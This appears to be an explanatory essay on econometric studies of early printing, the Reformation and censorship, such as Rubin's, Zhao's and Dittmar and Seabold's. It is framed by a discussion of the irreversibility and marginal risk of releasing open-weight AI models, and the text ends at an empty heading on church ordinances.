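# What econometric studies of printing and censorship imply for releasing open-weight AI models

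## What open weights are, and how economists study printing and censorship

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set them by training the model on very large amounts of data. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so people can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host. Anthropic's Claude is closed, while DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are open-weight. People often call open-weight models "open source", though most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, object to the simple open-or-closed distinction because a developer can share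 or withhold each component separately. The weights matter most for the question of release because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's consent.

Nobody can take back published weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a significant barrier for many casual misusers, but anyone who saved a copy can upload it elsewhere. Faults are also harder to fix than in a closed model, because the developer cannot update every user's copy at once and can only publish a new version and hope that people install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, treat it as a defining feature of the problem that a company can open a closed model later but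 cannot close an open one. A developer or government that might want to restrict a release therefore has to decide beforehand.

The decision to release a model's weights is usually judged by marginal risk, the extra harm that the release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. Marginal risk is hard to estimate, and many small increases can add up to a large one. Release also has benefits, because people who hold the weights themselves can use them for safety research, adapt them to neglected languages, and run them on private data that must stay on site. The value of a restriction also depends on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, and on whether a rule in one country has any effect on weights published in another.

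Several writers have compared AI to the printing press. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) classed large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as means by which people use information that others have gathered. They wanted the historical record to inform research and policy, and pointed out that editors, peer review and libel law came about through long effort by people inside and outside the printing trade. At the VivaTech conference, French Tech Journal reported, the computer scientist Yann LeCun compared present-day efforts to limit open-source AI to the resistance of the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire to the press. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) complain that people who use the analogy seldom specify whether they mean the scale of copying, the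 damage to established authorities, or the speed of cultural change. They separate the effects of the machine itself, such as thousands of identical texts, from those that depended on other people's choices. They count the splitting of the Catholic Church among the latter, because it needed translators and the protection of princes.

### From Mainz to the Roman Indexes

Johannes Gutenberg and his business partners developed printing with movable type at Mainz around 1450. Workers arranged single metal letters into a page, inked them, pressed paper against them, and then took the page apart to reuse the letters. Making the letters was the difficult part. The mixture of metals and the casting method were trade secrets, and the first known manual on type production did not appear until 1540. As a result, the economist Jeremiah Dittmar writes in a column for the economics site VoxEU, the master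 printers who set up shop across Europe before 1500 were overwhelmingly German, and most had learned the craft from Gutenberg's circle or its former apprentices. By 1500 they had established presses in 205 cities, though 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had none. Scribes, princes and the Church did not resist printing in these years, and craft guild rules did not cover it.

Controls on printing came later. In 1517 Martin Luther, a theology professor at Wittenberg, circulated 95 theses against the sale of indulgences, the Church's remissions of punishment for sin. Printers reproduced the theses quickly and widely, and the quarrel grew into the Protestant Reformation. Monarchs also restricted printing. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, points out that they presented the restrictions as protection against unrest rather than as defence of their own power.

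In 1544 the theology faculty of the University of Paris printed the first formal Index, an official list of forbidden books and authors issued by a Catholic authority. Pope Paul IV issued a Roman Index in 1559, and his successor, Pius IV, replaced it in 1564 with a revised list prepared by a commission of the Council of Trent, the Church's reforming assembly. An Index could forbid one title or everything a person had written, and an indexed author is anyone it named on either ground. Its force depended on jurisdiction, the territory in which an authority can enforce its rules. A Roman ban did not bind a printer in Calvinist Geneva, so bans could cause displacement, meaning that banned production moves to places the censor does not control.

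### What a press cost and what it made cheaper

A printer had to pay for nearly everything before selling any copies. Bibliopolis, a Dutch reference site on the history of the book, lists the expenses as one or more presses, cast type, ink, paper or vellum, and skilled compositors and pressmen whom the owner had to keep on until the job was finished. Some printers formed temporary partnerships to finance a single book.

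Once the type was set, each further copy cost little. Suppose that setting the type for a book costs 300 florins and each copy then takes one florin of paper and presswork. Each copy costs two florins in an edition of 300 and 1.30 in an edition of 1,000. A scribe, by contrast, spends as much labour on the hundredth copy as on the first. Print runs grew accordingly. Gutenberg printed about 175 copies of his Bible, according to Bibliopolis, and the first printers in Italy usually made 275 to 300 copies of a book between 1465 and 1471. In the sixteenth century, according to the encyclopedia EHNE, print runs averaged 1,000 copies for scholarly works and 2,000 for books of general interest.

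Dittmar and Seabold, in the LSE Business Review, found from archival prices that the raw price of books fell by 2.4 per cent a year for more than a century after the press was invented. At that rate, a book that cost 100 florins would cost about 9 a hundred years later. Part of the fall came from books becoming plainer. After adjusting for content, format and illustration, they found a decline of 1.7 per cent a year, which would bring the same book to about 18 florins. *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025), an economics paper whose abstract appeared on the blog Marginal Revolution, attributes the plainer books to printing, which gave publishers a reason to produce shorter, simpler books for poorer and less literate buyers. It also gave them a reason to trade many different titles over distance instead of all competing with the same ones at home. Transport remained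 expensive, however, because books were heavy and damp ruined them. Many cities also had only one printing firm.

### Separating cause from correlation

Printers went where they expected to sell books, which meant merchant cities and university towns. These places differed from their neighbours in many other ways, and every study of early printing has to account for this. If towns with presses turned Protestant more often, the press may have been the cause. But another factor, such as wealth, may have led to both the press and the conversion, a problem economists call omitted variable bias. Or printers may have moved to towns where Protestant customers already lived, which is called reverse causality.

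**Regression with controls** is the simplest remedy. The researcher compares towns with and without a press while holding other recorded features fixed. Take 100 invented towns, half of them with a press. Of the 50 with a press, 31 turn Protestant, and of the 50 without, 14 do, a gap of 34 percentage points. Now suppose that 40 of the press towns are large, against only 10 of the others:

| Invented towns | With a press | Without a press | Gap |
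|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 28 of 40 (70%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 10 points |
| Small | 3 of 10 (30%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 10 points |
| All | 31 of 50 (62%) | 14 of 50 (28%) | 34 points |

The regression puts the same facts in one line:

chance of turning Protestant (%) = 20 + 10 × press + 40 × large

Here "press" and "large" equal 1 for a town that has the feature and 0 otherwise. Among towns of the same size, those with a press are 10 percentage points more likely to convert. The other 24 points of the raw gap come from size, since large towns are 40 points more likely to convert and make up 80 per cent of the press towns but 20 per cent of the rest (40 × 0.6 = 24). The weakness of this method is that it can hold fixed only what someone recorded. Tax rolls may give a rough idea of a town's wealth, but not of its taste for religious argument.

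**An instrumental variable** can deal with unrecorded differences. It shifts the supposed cause and affects the outcome in no other way. Distance from Mainz is a candidate, because the men who could cast type set out from there, and Dittmar used it in his work on city growth. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 towns near Mainz get a press, compared with 20 of 100 distant towns. Later, 50 of the near towns and 40 of the distant ones open a school. Nearness therefore brings 40 extra presses and 10 extra schools per hundred towns. If it affects schools only through presses, a press raises a town's chance of having a school by 10/40, or 25 percentage points. That estimate applies to towns where getting a press depended on distance. It may not apply to a city like Venice, which would have attracted printers from anywhere.

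The estimate depends on that "only" being true. If the towns near Mainz also grew rich on the Rhine trade and spent the money on schools, the 25 points include the effect of the trade. Researchers can check whether near and distant towns looked alike before 1450, but no calculation proves the condition, so they have to defend it with historical evidence. Becker, Pfaff and Rubin (2016) surveyed this literature in *Causes and Consequences of the Protestant Reformation*. They thought instrumental variables were a significant advance on earlier techniques, but advised economists to pay more attention to historical context when choosing and justifying them. They also cautioned that much of the research is about the Holy Roman Empire, the collection of mostly German territories in which Luther lived. Its many separate rulers and well-kept records make comparisons possible, but the results may not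 apply elsewhere.

**Difference-in-differences** suits events with a date, such as the publication of an Index. The researcher compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose printers in one city produce 100 editions a year when the bishop bans a list of authors, and 70 a year a decade later. In a second city outside the bishop's jurisdiction, output falls from 80 to 70 over the same period because trade is bad everywhere. The estimated effect of the ban is then a loss of 30 − 10 = 20 editions a year. Lasting differences between the cities, such as their size, don't affect this estimate, because it uses only the changes in output.

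This relies on **the parallel-trends assumption** that, without the ban, output in the censored city would have changed as it did in the other one. Suppose that in the decade before the ban, output was already falling by three editions a year in the censored city and by one in the other. If those trends had continued for ten years, output would have fallen by 30 and 10 without a ban, so the ban would account for none of the 20 "lost" editions. Researchers therefore plot the years before the event to check whether the gap between the cities was already changing. A steady gap supports the assumption but doesn't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel afterwards. The estimate can also be wrong if printing moves from one city to the other. If five of the banned editions moved to the second city, its output would otherwise have fallen by 15, to 65. The censored city then lost 15 editions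 because of the ban, but five of them were printed in the second city, so the total loss was 10, half of what the simple subtraction gave.

### The Universal Short Title Catalogue

Edition counts in this field come largely from the Universal Short Title Catalogue, a free online database at the University of St Andrews. The historian Andrew Pettegree started it in 1995 as a project on French religious books. Locke-Jones (2021) recounts in *The Universal Short Title Catalogue* that the team widened it to books in every language printed up to 1650 and opened it to the public in 2011 with 362,000 records. Each record describes an edition, meaning all the copies printed from one setting of type, and gives its author, printer, place and year where the cataloguers could establish them. Economists can use these records to count how many editions of an author's work a city's printers issued each year.

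Many editions have vanished, as Pettegree argues in his opening chapter to Bruni and Pettegree's *Lost Books* (2016). The collected works of St Ambrose, printed at Basel in 1492, survive in more than 150 copies, so it is unlikely that another edition of the time disappeared without trace. The French romance *Paris et Vienne* survives in six fifteenth-century editions, five of them in a single copy each, so there were probably others. Around 30 per cent of the books known from before 1601 exist in only one copy. The University of St Andrews puts the share above 40 per cent for the items its team has surveyed.

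Scholars estimate the number of lost editions by plotting how many editions survive in three copies, in two and in one, and extending the line to zero. For French-language books printed between 1470 and 1600, the counts are 4,521, 8,165 and 21,119. The cautious version of the projection gives about 59,000 lost editions, more than the roughly 52,000 that survive. Large Latin volumes bought for libraries survived better than cheap, heavily used books. These losses matter for studies of censorship because, if officials and frightened owners burned every copy of a forbidden edition, it drops out of the catalogue, and the destruction of books already in circulation looks like a fall in printing.

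Such data also miss smuggling, because a record gives the place of printing but not where the copies went. Even the place can be wrong, since printers of forbidden books sometimes put a false city on the title page. The number of editions doesn't measure readership either. An edition of 300 copies counts the same as one of 2,000, and a pamphlet read aloud in a tavern reached people who owned no books. Pettegree adds that the books that survive best, often in pristine condition, may have survived because hardly anyone opened them.

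## Early presses and the spread of the Reformation

The economist Jared Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014) found that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600 than cities without one. Luther called the press God's "highest and ultimate gift of grace" for carrying the Gospel forward, but historians have been less sure of its importance. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, in *The Coming of the Book*, dismissed as ridiculous the idea that the Reformation was the child of printing. Others have stressed preaching and conversation, since most people could not read.

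His argument starts with pamphlets. These were about eight pages long, so they were cheap to buy and easy to hide, and literate people read them aloud to those who could not read. Shipping was expensive and printers could copy each other's work because there was no copyright, so texts spread mainly through reprinting. A city with a press would therefore have had Protestant writing sooner and more cheaply than a city without one. Luther gave printers plenty to copy, writing 30 works between 1517 and 1520 that sold more than 300,000 copies.

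### A comparison of 756 cities

In a working draft with the same main title, Rubin (2012) described the data in detail. His sample covers 756 cities in central and western Europe, 178 of which had a press by 1500. The share of cities that had adopted the Reformation was 11 per cent by 1530, 29 per cent by 1560 and 34 per cent by 1600.

A plain count gives the theory little support:

| Cities | Protestant in 1600, with a press | Protestant in 1600, without a press |
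|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people or more | 26 of 105 (25%) | 15 of 91 (16%) |
| Fewer than 10,000 | 27 of 73 (37%) | 188 of 487 (39%) |
| All | 53 of 178 (30%) | 203 of 578 (35%) |

None of these gaps is large enough to rule out chance. National differences also distort the totals. Northern Italy had many presses and stayed Catholic, while England had only four press towns by 1500 and became Protestant because its monarchs did.

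Rubin therefore controlled for each city's population, access to water, membership of the Hanseatic League of trading towns, and the size and nearness of other cities. He also controlled for whether it had a university or a bishop, and whether it was a free imperial city, which answered only to the emperor, or was ruled by a lay lord or a churchman. The remaining controls were its region and its distances from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement. He measured all of these before the Reformation could have altered them. For universities he went back to 1450, because a press might have attracted scholars.

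He estimated the effect with a probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 100 per cent. A probit cannot use regions where every city made the same choice, so Italy, Spain, England and Scandinavia dropped out, leaving 200 cities for 1530, 361 for 1560 and 316 for 1600. In these samples, a city with a press was 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 11 points more likely in 1600. For 1530 the difference was practically zero.

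The zero estimate is hard to reconcile with the theory that pamphlets spread the Reformation, because the press should then have mattered most in the first years, when the ideas were new. Rubin suspected that the Church's role in where printers settled masked the effect. The Church was one of the printers' best customers, so they settled in bishops' seats and university towns, which were slow to convert. Controls for bishops and universities capture some of this, but there are no records of how many people in each town could read before 1450, or how much influence the clergy had. If such unrecorded features attracted printers and also discouraged conversion, the regression would understate the press's effect.

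### Distance from Mainz as an instrument

To get around this problem, Rubin used Dittmar's instrumental variable, distance from Mainz, where the first printers learned their craft. He first predicted each city's chance of having a press from its distance to Mainz and all the controls. In the sample for 1600, doubling the distance lowered that chance by about 13 percentage points. He then estimated how Protestantism varied with this predicted chance, rather than with the actual presence of a press. He estimated that a press made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 43.6 points by 1560 and 28.7 points by 1600.

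The effect now appears early, as the theory predicts, and shrinks as more cities acquire presses and the Catholic Church organises its response. The estimates are much larger than the probit's, as expected if the Church's influence had been hiding the effect. They are also imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points for 1600, so the data are compatible with an effect of anywhere from about 1 to about 56 points.

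If doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowers its chance of having a press by 13 percentage points, and a press raises its chance of being Protestant by 29 points, then doubling the distance should lower its chance of being Protestant by about four points (0.13 × 0.29 ≈ 0.04). Rubin found a fall of roughly that size, and the two-stage method attributes all of it to printing. Any other cause of that four-point difference would account for the entire result.

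Rubin gave several reasons to think there was no such cause. The output-weighted average distance of the leading German-speaking printing cities from Mainz grew from 47 miles in the 1450s and 1460s to 152 in the 1490s, which is consistent with printing spreading outwards from Mainz. After controls, distance from Mainz did not predict whether a city was free, had a bishop, belonged to the Hanseatic League or had grown quickly in the fifteenth century. Mainz was the seat of an archbishop, but it was not a centre of the Reformation.

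In the draft, the link between distance and presses has an F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, of 11 to 14, just over the traditional minimum of 10. The link is weaker when Rubin keeps only the German lands, where most of the religious variation was. When he replaces the two-stage method with a bivariate probit, which estimates the two yes-or-no outcomes together, the effect for 1600 becomes negative but not statistically significant. The 1600 finding, which appears in the published abstract, therefore depends partly on the estimation method.

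### Why the figures differ between versions

People quote three figures for Rubin's result: 57.4, 52.1 and 29 points. They answer different questions.

| Version | What counts as having a press | Where | Protestant by | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 2011 draft | A press within 10 miles | Holy Roman Empire | 1600 | 57.4 |
| Rubin, 2012 draft | A press in the city | Regions of Europe with mixed religion | 1530 | 52.1 |
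| Rubin, 2012 draft | A press in the city | Regions of Europe with mixed religion | 1600 | 28.7 |
| Rubin, 2014 article | A press in the city | Europe | 1600 | At least 29 |

The 52.1 and 28.7 estimates come from the same model and differ only in the date of the outcome. The published figure matches the later date. The 57.4 comes from Rubin (2011), the first draft of *Printing and Protestants*, which counted a city as having access to print if there was a press there or within ten miles, because transport costs would have kept most printed works from travelling much further. Rubin preferred that measure at the time partly because distance from Mainz predicted it better than it predicted whether a city had its own press, for which he warned that the instrument was weak within the Empire. Across Europe, he used whether a city had its own press, because towns lay closer together near Mainz,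 which was a problem for the nearby-press measure.

### Zhao's critique of "distance from" instruments

Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, objected to all instruments of this kind. Most of the paper's evidence concerns distance from Wittenberg, which Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann used in 2009 as an instrument for Protestantism to test whether Protestant regions grew richer. Zhao argued that distance from Mainz has the same faults.

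Both instruments depend on ideas or skills spreading outwards in rough circles and reaching near places first, but Luther's writings did not spread this way. By the end of 1517 printers had issued them in Leipzig, Nuremberg, Landshut and Basel, near the far edge of the Empire, and by January 1518 papal theologians in Rome were examining the theses. Zhao listed the 63 cities that printed Luther between 1517 and 1530 and found no relation between their distance from Wittenberg and the year they started. Printers more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg, about as far as Cologne or Augsburg, produced almost half of a sample of 904 editions of Luther's pamphlets. For titles printed in several cities, the average delay between the inner and the outer zone was about a month.

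Zhao pointed out that presses had reached more than 120 cities in what are now 12 countries by 1480. The technology was so widely available that distance from Mainz should hardly have mattered for printing by 1500. Having an early press also did not predict whether a city's printing trade would last.

This argument is more persuasive for pamphlets than for presses. A traveller could carry a pamphlet across the Empire in weeks, but a press needed type, capital and someone who knew the craft. Many large cities still had no press in 1500. Even if presses were common across Europe, some towns could still be more likely than others to have one.

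The statistical objection is harder to answer. The economist Davide Cantoni had found that German cities closer to Wittenberg were more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Zhao reran his regression with all its controls, replacing Wittenberg with each of 25 other places. Some had a part in the Reformation, and others were arbitrary, such as a spot in the Black Forest and Karl Marx's birthplace. Distance was statistically significant for 24 of the 25. Nearness to Rome, the seat of the pope, appeared to make a city more likely to be Protestant, as did nearness to Vienna, the seat of the Catholic Habsburgs. Measured on a common scale, Rome's apparent effect was more than three times Wittenberg's, which ranked 23rd of 26.

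Zhao explained this by spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring places to resemble each other. Anything that changes gradually across a map will correlate with distance from almost any point on it. Zhao simulated a square country in which an outcome depended entirely on distance from one randomly placed centre, then regressed the outcome on distance from a second random point that had no influence. Over 100 pairs of points with 1,000 trials each, distance from the second point was significant at the 5 per cent level 94 per cent of the time. Even when the outcome had spread from 50 separate centres, the irrelevant distance was significant at the stricter 1 per cent level 60 per cent of the time. Unlike the 25-place test, these simulations are harsher than real research, because their outcomes contain no random variation and their regressions have no controls.

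When distance from a city is used as an instrumental variable, it is very hard to defend the assumption that it affects the outcome only through the variable being studied. In the Prussian data that Becker and Woessmann used, distance from Wittenberg closely tracks distance from Berlin, and Berlin affected nineteenth-century prosperity for reasons unrelated to Luther. When Zhao controlled for distance from Berlin, distance from Wittenberg no longer predicted Protestantism well enough to serve as an instrument. Distance from Mainz similarly reflects distance from everything else in the middle Rhine.

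The answer can also change with the choice of city. Thirteen of the 25 alternatives roughly met or exceeded the traditional threshold for strength, but their results conflicted. Using distance from Wittenberg implied that Protestantism raised literacy, while using distance from Rome or Geneva implied that it lowered it. Zhao also cited recent work by econometricians who want an F-statistic above 100 before they trust a conventional significance test. Wittenberg, at 74, and Mainz, at 11 to 14 in Rubin's work, both fall short of that, though Zhao acknowledged that scholars disagree widely about which standard to apply.

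Rubin had anticipated some of this in the 2011 draft, where he tried distances from other major cities in place of Mainz. Within the Empire, none of them predicted presses as distance from Mainz did. Across Europe, only distance from Mainz strongly predicted presses on every measure, though distance from Rome also strongly predicted how many books a city printed. So there is some evidence that Mainz was special for printing, which is more than Zhao found for Wittenberg and Protestantism. But even if the link between Mainz and presses is real, towns near Mainz may have differed in other ways.

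Rubin's own regressions also include distance from Wittenberg, but only as a control. This is less of a problem because a control only has to absorb differences between regions, whatever their cause, while an instrument has to affect the outcome through a single channel. Doubling the distance from Wittenberg was associated with a fall of about 27 percentage points in the chance of being Protestant in 1600, but this does not show that Wittenberg itself made its neighbours Protestant.

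After Zhao's critique, Rubin's controlled comparison still stands because it doesn't depend on the instrument. It shows that cities with early presses were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 1600, but no more likely in 1530. Rubin thought the true effect was larger because the Church attracted printers, which is plausible but rests on features nobody recorded. His instrumental estimates of 29 and 52 points hold only if distance from Mainz, the instrument, was not connected with conversion in any way other than through printing. Zhao did not show that it was, and did not offer a replacement instrument.

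### Clocks, presses and skilled towns

Unrecorded skill is another possible confounder, and it might have pushed the estimate up. *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2021) examines this possibility by comparing 764 cities, 30 per cent of which had a public mechanical clock by 1450. Building and repairing a tower clock required fine metalwork, and about 60 per cent of early clockmakers were blacksmiths, goldsmiths or locksmiths. Gutenberg was also a goldsmith. Towns with clocks therefore already had the kind of craftsmen a printer needed.

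Clocks were not distributed at random either, so the researchers used solar eclipses as an instrumental variable. They counted how often a place had seen at least two eclipses within a hundred years between 800 and 1283, when Europe's first mechanical clock appeared. They reasoned that repeated eclipses aroused interest in astronomy, which led people to build instruments for measuring the sky, and that many early clocks developed from these instruments. At Mechelen in Flanders, which had several total eclipses before the thirteenth century, the astronomer Henry Bate drew up tables for predicting eclipses and claimed to have built an instrument that told the time. The town was also one of the first to put up a public clock.

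Using this instrument, they estimated that a clock made a town 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500. A comparison of towns before and after they acquired clocks found no extra presses beforehand, but this is weak evidence because no town had a press before 1450. In a separate set of 2,033 mostly small German places, where eclipses varied little, the estimated effect of a clock was between 162 and 238 points. A probability cannot rise by more than 100 points, and the researchers attributed these impossible estimates to a weak instrument.

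The three-stage estimate uses eclipses to predict clocks, clocks and distance from Mainz to predict presses, and clocks and presses together to predict Protestantism. It aims to separate the effect of a press from the effect of being a skilled town. With clocks taken into account, a press still raised a town's chance of being Protestant by 33 points in 1530, 42 in 1560 and 36 in 1600. The clock's own effect was sizeable for 1560 and 1600 in one specification but close to zero in a simpler linear model. Its influence appears to have run mainly through printing. For 1530, a 40-point increase in the chance of having a press, multiplied by the press's 33-point effect, gives a 13-point increase in the chance of being Protestant.

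These results make it less likely that the press was merely a sign of a clever, well-equipped town. They don't resolve Zhao's objection, because the press stage still uses distance from Mainz, with an F-statistic of 12. Two of the robustness checks also leave some doubt. Towns under one ruler often changed religion together, so they are not independent observations. When the researchers grouped towns by territory instead of by country, the press effects for 1560 and 1600 were no longer statistically significant at conventional levels. The researchers also tested for the problem Zhao described, that neighbouring towns may have similar errors. The first two stages passed, but the test statistic for the final stage exceeded the usual warning level for 1560 and 1600. The researchers cautioned that the test is not strictly comparable for this kind of regression.

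### Rulers, students and the Hussite comparison

Whatever a town's citizens had read, its rulers had to adopt the new religion, and many had material reasons to do so. Councils that accepted the Reformation usually abolished the clergy's privileges and confiscated or destroyed Church property. Princes welcomed preachers who strengthened their position against the bishops. In Rubin's regression for 1600 without the instrument, being a free imperial city raised the chance of being Protestant by 29 percentage points and having a lay lord raised it by about 21, both compared with cities under a churchman. Having a press raised it by 11 points.

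The ruler's choice was close to decisive for small towns. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let each prince in the Empire settle the religion of his territory. Of the 38 political units in the German data that Boerner and colleagues used, only the group of free cities contained both Protestant and Catholic places, so a local press could have had no visible effect in the other 37. The researchers replied that larger towns often influenced their prince's decision, which is why they and Rubin study cities. Even so, the 1600 data partly reflect the decisions of a few dozen rulers.

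Cantoni argued that neighbours' choices also influenced rulers. A Protestant neighbour was a military ally against the Catholic emperor and a model for reorganising the local church, so conversion would spread outwards from Electoral Saxony, the state that contained Wittenberg. Zhao replied that Electoral Saxony's territory was interlaced with that of Albertine Saxony, a leading Catholic power in the 1520s, and that Prussia and Hesse had converted at about the same time as Electoral Saxony. This weakens the case for Electoral Saxony as the single source, but it doesn't show that neighbours had no influence.

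Personal contact is another explanation for the spread of the Reformation, one of several that Becker and colleagues surveyed. Hyojoung Kim and Steven Pfaff (2012) traced the spread of reform to university students, who took evangelical ideas home from Wittenberg or Basel and orthodox ones from Cologne or Louvain. Becker, Yuan Hsiao, Pfaff and Rubin (2020) reconstructed Luther's own network from his letters, his visits and the enrolment of students at Wittenberg, and found that towns with ties to him were more likely to convert. Rubin also wrote the earlier study of printing, so this one is probably not meant to refute it. The preachers who won over a town were mostly educated priests and scholars, and pamphlets gave them arguments to use in sermons. Where a town had both preachers and pamphlets, a regression has difficulty separating their effects.

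The comparison with earlier reformers bears on whether the Reformation could have succeeded without print. In the 2011 draft, Rubin pointed out that John Wycliffe in England and Jan Hus in Bohemia, who both lived before Gutenberg's press, had complained of similar abuses, and that the Church had been able to suppress them. The Council of Constance burned Hus in 1415.

But Luther had other advantages. Pope Leo X held back at first because he needed the support of Luther's ruler, Friedrich III of Saxony, in the coming imperial election. After the Church reopened the case, Friedrich had Luther abducted and hidden to save him from a death sentence. In 1521 an imperial assembly at Worms banned Luther's books throughout the Empire, but many places did not enforce the ban. The Ottoman advance on central Europe, which the economist Murat Iyigun has studied, also led the emperor and the pope to make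 concessions to the reformers. The Hussites, meanwhile, fought off several crusades and kept their own church in Bohemia, so a reform movement could survive without print, although theirs did not spread across Europe. With so few cases and so many differences between them, the comparison makes it plausible that print was necessary but cannot prove it.

The city studies measure whether a town with its own press was more likely to convert than a town without one. If pamphlets from Augsburg also converted people in towns that had no printer, the comparison misses that effect. By 1525, when the first territories officially turned Protestant, printers in 27 cities had published at least 778 editions of Luther's pamphlets, and few German towns can have been out of their reach. Print could therefore have been essential to the Reformation as a whole and still explain only a modest part of the differences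 between towns.

The same studies treat every press alike, though printers also produced books for the Catholic Church, so the measured effect of a press is the net effect of printing for both sides. Cologne produced more editions than any other German-speaking city in the 1470s and 1480s, had a university hostile to Luther, and stayed Catholic. Leipzig led in the 1490s and was still Catholic in 1530 under the rulers of Albertine Saxony, though it later converted. Strasbourg and Nuremberg printed less than Cologne and were Protestant by 1530. All four cities had several printers, so the presence of a press cannot explain these differences. This is one reason Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold turned to studying competition between presses.

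## Competition between printers, church law and city growth

According to *New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017), 83 European cities had at least one active printing firm in 1500. Of these, 42 per cent had only one and 24 per cent had five or more. The shares hardly changed over the next 75 years, although the number of printing cities rose to 188. Because books were expensive to move, a printer's main rivals worked in the same city. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) cites a shipment of 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain, for which transport and insurance cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. A lone printer could therefore set prices and choose titles with little competition.

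A lone printer also had a reason to avoid Luther. German city councils mostly opposed reform at first, and they usually gave all their official printing to one firm, which could lose the contract if it printed Protestant pamphlets. Where several firms competed, those without the contract had less to lose and more reason to sell something different. *Print and the Reformation*, a 2017 article in *Church History*, describes early printing as a conservative trade in which printers kept issuing the same medieval favourites and unsold copies piled up. In Basel, where printers had specialised in Latin books for the university, Adam Petri came to dominate the local market for Lutheran writing. Printers did not need to believe what they printed. All five leading firms in Strasbourg produced Protestant works, including that of Johann Grüninger, a committed Catholic, and Johan Knappe of Erfurt published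 both Luther and the pope's condemnation of him.

### When a master printer died

Printers went where the readers were, so comparing cities with many and few printers would not show that competition mattered. *New media, competition and growth* (Dittmar 2015) therefore uses printers' deaths to find changes in competition that had nothing to do with readers. It draws on yearly records of more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities between 1454 and 1600. Printers usually put their names in their books, so when a firm's books began to carry the name of a widow or heirs, its owner had probably just died.

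The death of a master printer could disrupt a whole city's printing trade. The master chose the titles, managed the workers and cultivated authors, and the widow or heirs who took over often lacked the same training and contacts. Printers also made agreements to limit competition, which tended to collapse when one of the parties died. For example, the two largest printers in Venice formed a syndicate in 1480, but it dissolved when both died within a year. Newcomers normally found it hard to enter the trade, because a full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, but it was easier when the established firm was in trouble.

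After an owner died, the firm printed much less. But new firms entered the city, and both competition and the city's total output rose and stayed higher. Dittmar and Seabold found that new local firms opened in the year of the death and printers from other cities began to arrive a year later.

They found that, within the same city and decade, each additional firm was associated with 2.9 more editions a year. They then used deaths as an instrumental variable, which counts only the variation in the number of firms that came from deaths. This gave estimates of 3.6 more editions using deaths over the previous ten years and 6.9 using deaths over the previous two, both with wide margins of error. In the LSE Business Review, they reported that an additional firm lowered local book prices by 25 per cent.

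The timing of a printer's death is unlikely to depend on what readers want. But a city with more printers will have more deaths, so the researchers controlled for how many firms each city had beforehand. Inscriptions in books miss firms that closed when the owner died. For German-speaking cities, the researchers used a biographical dictionary of printers, which covers those firms too and separates working printers from retired ones. A death also damaged the printer's own firm, but this would have lowered the city's output, so it cannot explain the rise.

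### Protestant books

To measure the spread of Protestant ideas, Dittmar and Seabold had to work out which religious editions were Protestant, because the Universal Short Title Catalogue doesn't record it. Sixteenth-century titles often described a book's contents at length, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to the titles of 459 authors whose religion they knew. "The young Christians", for instance, was a typical Protestant phrase and "sacrament of the altar" a typical Catholic one. The model classified 86 per cent of these authors correctly and did about as well on authors held back to test it.

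They then compared 191 German-speaking cities by the number of firms active between 1508 and 1517, before the Reformation could have attracted printers. They controlled for each city's size, earlier output, type of ruler and distance from Wittenberg. The estimates below also compare each city only with others in the same region, a grid square about 210 kilometres across.

| Religious output, 1518–1554 | One firm, compared with none | Two or more firms, compared with one |
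|---|---|---|
| Number of Protestant editions | −1 | +265 |
| Chance of at least 50 Protestant editions | +16 points | +34 points |
| Number of Catholic editions | −8 | +3 |
| Chance of at least 50 Catholic editions | −9 points | +31 points |

Having a single printing firm in a city made almost no difference to the number of Protestant editions printed there. Competition between firms was associated with 265 more Protestant editions over 37 years, or about seven a year. The number of Catholic editions hardly changed, though cities with competing firms were more likely to print at least 50 of them.

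The contrast between the two religions is weaker when Dittmar and Seabold use printers' deaths between 1508 and 1517 as the instrument. An extra firm then adds about 134 Protestant editions and 56 Catholic ones. It raises the chance of at least ten Protestant editions by 13 percentage points, and of at least ten Catholic editions by 22. Competition therefore seems to have increased religious printing on both sides, and to have added more Protestant editions, though they could not consistently rule out an equal effect.

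The firm count includes every firm active at any time in the decade before the Reformation. If a printer died and one newcomer took over the market, the count would rise by one, even though the city never had more firms working at the same time. The estimates based on printers' deaths may therefore partly measure the effect of new firms without ties to the council, rather than the effect of more rivals.

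*Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, an earlier version of the work by Dittmar and Seabold, found that competition between printers mattered more in cities with the least autonomy from feudal lords. This would make sense if a lord could easily pressure one printer but had more trouble pressuring several.

### Church ordinances

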